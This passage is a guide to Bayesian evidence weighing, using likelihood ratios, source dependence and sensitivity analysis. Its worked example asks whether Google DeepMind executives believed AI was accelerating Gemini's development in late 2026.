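Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each ratio measures what its item adds to those already counted. Suppose a reader begins at even odds and finds four items, each twice as likely to appear if the developer holds the belief than if it doesn't. If the items are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If all four repeat one source, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If the last three mostly repeat the first, but each adds new reporting that has a ratio of 1.1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

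Kavukcuoglu's interview is a real example. Five articles retell it or draw on reports of it: those by Faisal, Radar Digital and 商傳媒, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), and Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (2026). A reader who started at 40%, gave each article a likelihood ratio of 2 and kept the October report at 0.5 would move to 91%. Counting the interview once, with a ratio of 2, would leave the reader at 40%.

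The retellings differ enough to look like separate reporting. The News International reports that Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement "a major factor", Faridi reports "a significant factor", and 商傳媒 says he gave it most of the credit. Faisal dates the first of the four Gemini releases to October 13, while 商傳媒 dates it to September 30, the day Google announced Argon but withheld it from the public. These differences are a reason to find the original interview before relying on any particular wording, but they add no new evidence about what Kavukcuoglu believes.

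METR's study is a harder case because METR did its own analysis and could have reached a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic supplied the data, so an error in its records could have affected both Anthropic's estimate and METR's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's findings are consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have said. The agreement with Anthropic deserves less weight than it would if METR had collected the data itself.

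A simple test for dependence is whether the second item would have appeared even if the first were wrong. An outlet that retells interviews would have published its article whether or not Kavukcuoglu meant what he said, so the article's ratio is 1 once the interview is on the list.

### Which number matters most

The 46% result looks more precise than it is. The next table shows how it changes as one number at a time varies across its plausible range and the others stay fixed.

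| Number varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25%–55% | 30%–61% |
| October report | 0.15–0.9 | 21%–61% |
| Interview | 1.2–4 | 34%–63% |
| Agents' computing power | 1–2 | 40%–57% |
| Research on scientists | 0.9–1.1 | 44%–49% |

The October report matters most because it moves the answer by 40 percentage points. More articles about the interview would therefore help much less than Google's internal estimate of how fast the capability index would have risen if its researchers had not used AI. Even a rough one would narrow the range.

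The estimate ranges from 5% with every number at its lowest value to 91% with every number at its highest. The five judgements are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so this range is too wide to be useful, but it does show that the 46% figure isn't accurate to the percentage point. A fair description is "roughly even, perhaps 25% to 65%".

The threshold in the question affects the result even more than the ratios do. Suppose "substantially" meant 1.1 times as fast instead of 1.5. Most executives whose staff use AI every day probably believe that much, so a reader might start at 85%. The October report would be only weak evidence against it, with a ratio of perhaps 0.8. With the other ratios unchanged, the result is 92%. Two analysts who publish 46% and 92% may therefore agree about Google and differ only in how they define "substantially".

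### How this reasoning goes wrong

A reader who counts one source twice usually grows more confident without learning any new facts. In early November, a reader could have found METR's estimate in Bot Mutiny, Lorica, Mowshowitz, Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, and the Associated Press story that became Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Some of these add good analysis, but none adds a second measurement of Anthropic's speed. Writing the original source beside each item makes the repetition obvious.

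Some readers make every statement fit what they already think of the company. A cynic can say that Google hid its acceleration in October to avoid scrutiny and boasted about it in November to impress customers. A trusting reader can take both statements as candid. To catch this habit, work out the ratio for the statement the company did not make. If Kavukcuoglu would credit self-improvement with probability 0.6 when he believed in a large effect and 0.3 when he did not, then an interview in which he gave it no credit would have a ratio of

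(1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.57

and should lower the reader's estimate. Anyone who would have raised the estimate in either case is not using the interview as evidence. Specialists are not immune to this problem. At the workshop described by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, experts read the same signs of research automation in opposite ways.

Evidence about how much AI speeds up research also can't settle what executives believe about it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave recent models the job of discovering a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published. The models used thousands of dollars of computing time, and their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This doesn't rule out that DeepMind's leaders believe AI is speeding up their research. AI could speed up research a great deal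 without inventing new methods on its own, and people can also be wrong about their own speed. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but thought the tools were making them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is poor evidence about productivity now, but it is still a good example of that mistake.

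The starting estimate above separates whether AI is speeding up research from whether executives believe it is. Even if a reader became certain that AI was speeding up DeepMind's research by 1.5 times, the estimate would rise only to 65%, because executives might not have noticed. Arguments that confuse the two tend to contain many facts about AI and hardly any about what executives saw, wrote or did.

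Signs of sincerity also become less informative as companies learn what observers look for. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that people would keep overseeing the process. Almost any executive would say that whatever they believed, so it has a ratio of about 1. Talk of self-improvement may be losing its value as evidence too. According to 商傳媒, a start-up called Recursive recently raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to work on it. Suppose that a few years ago an executive would have credited self-improvement with probability 0.6 if AI really seemed to be making a large difference and 0.1 if it didn't, a ratio of 6. Now that the phrase attracts investors, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.4. A reader who started at 50% would once have moved to 86% after hearing the executive, but would now move only to 58%.

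A reader can tell that a sign is no longer informative by checking whether companies with very different records now display it. Outside review could also become uninformative if developers invite evaluators and then redact inconvenient findings. METR guarded against this in part by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's conclusions. A company that only wanted the appearance of scrutiny would be less willing to agree to those terms.

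### Recording a judgement

A written record lets the analyst, or a critic, find out later which number was wrong. It can be short:

| Entry | This case |
|---|---|
| Question, with people, date and threshold | Did most executives running Gemini's development believe on November 30, 2026 that AI was making their models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as they would without it? |
| Starting estimate and reason | 40%, from outside estimates at Anthropic and Google's use of similar tools |
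| Evidence, by original source | Google's October report, 0.5; Financial Times interview, 2; agents' computing power, 1.3; research on scientists, 1 |
| Result and range | 46%, plausibly 25% to 65% |
| Most doubtful number | The ratio for the October report |
| What would change the result | A finding of significant acceleration in the next Gemini safety report, to 74%; another finding of none, to 34% |
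| How and when to settle it | Internal documents or testimony from late 2026; review on December 1, 2027 |

The figures of 74% and 34% come from assuming that, after October, Google would report significant acceleration in its next safety report with probability 0.5 if the executives held the belief and 0.15 if they did not. Fixing those probabilities in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The next report would still be better evidence of beliefs in 2027 than in November 2026, so an analyst should check whether Google dates the start of any acceleration.

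The analyst should record new evidence on a new dated line and leave the old numbers unchanged. If internal papers show that the executives held the belief, the 46% estimate will have a Brier score of about 0.29, and if they show the opposite, about 0.21. Both are close to the 0.25 that a 50% estimate would always get, so an analyst would need many such records, including some with more confident estimates, to learn whether the method works.
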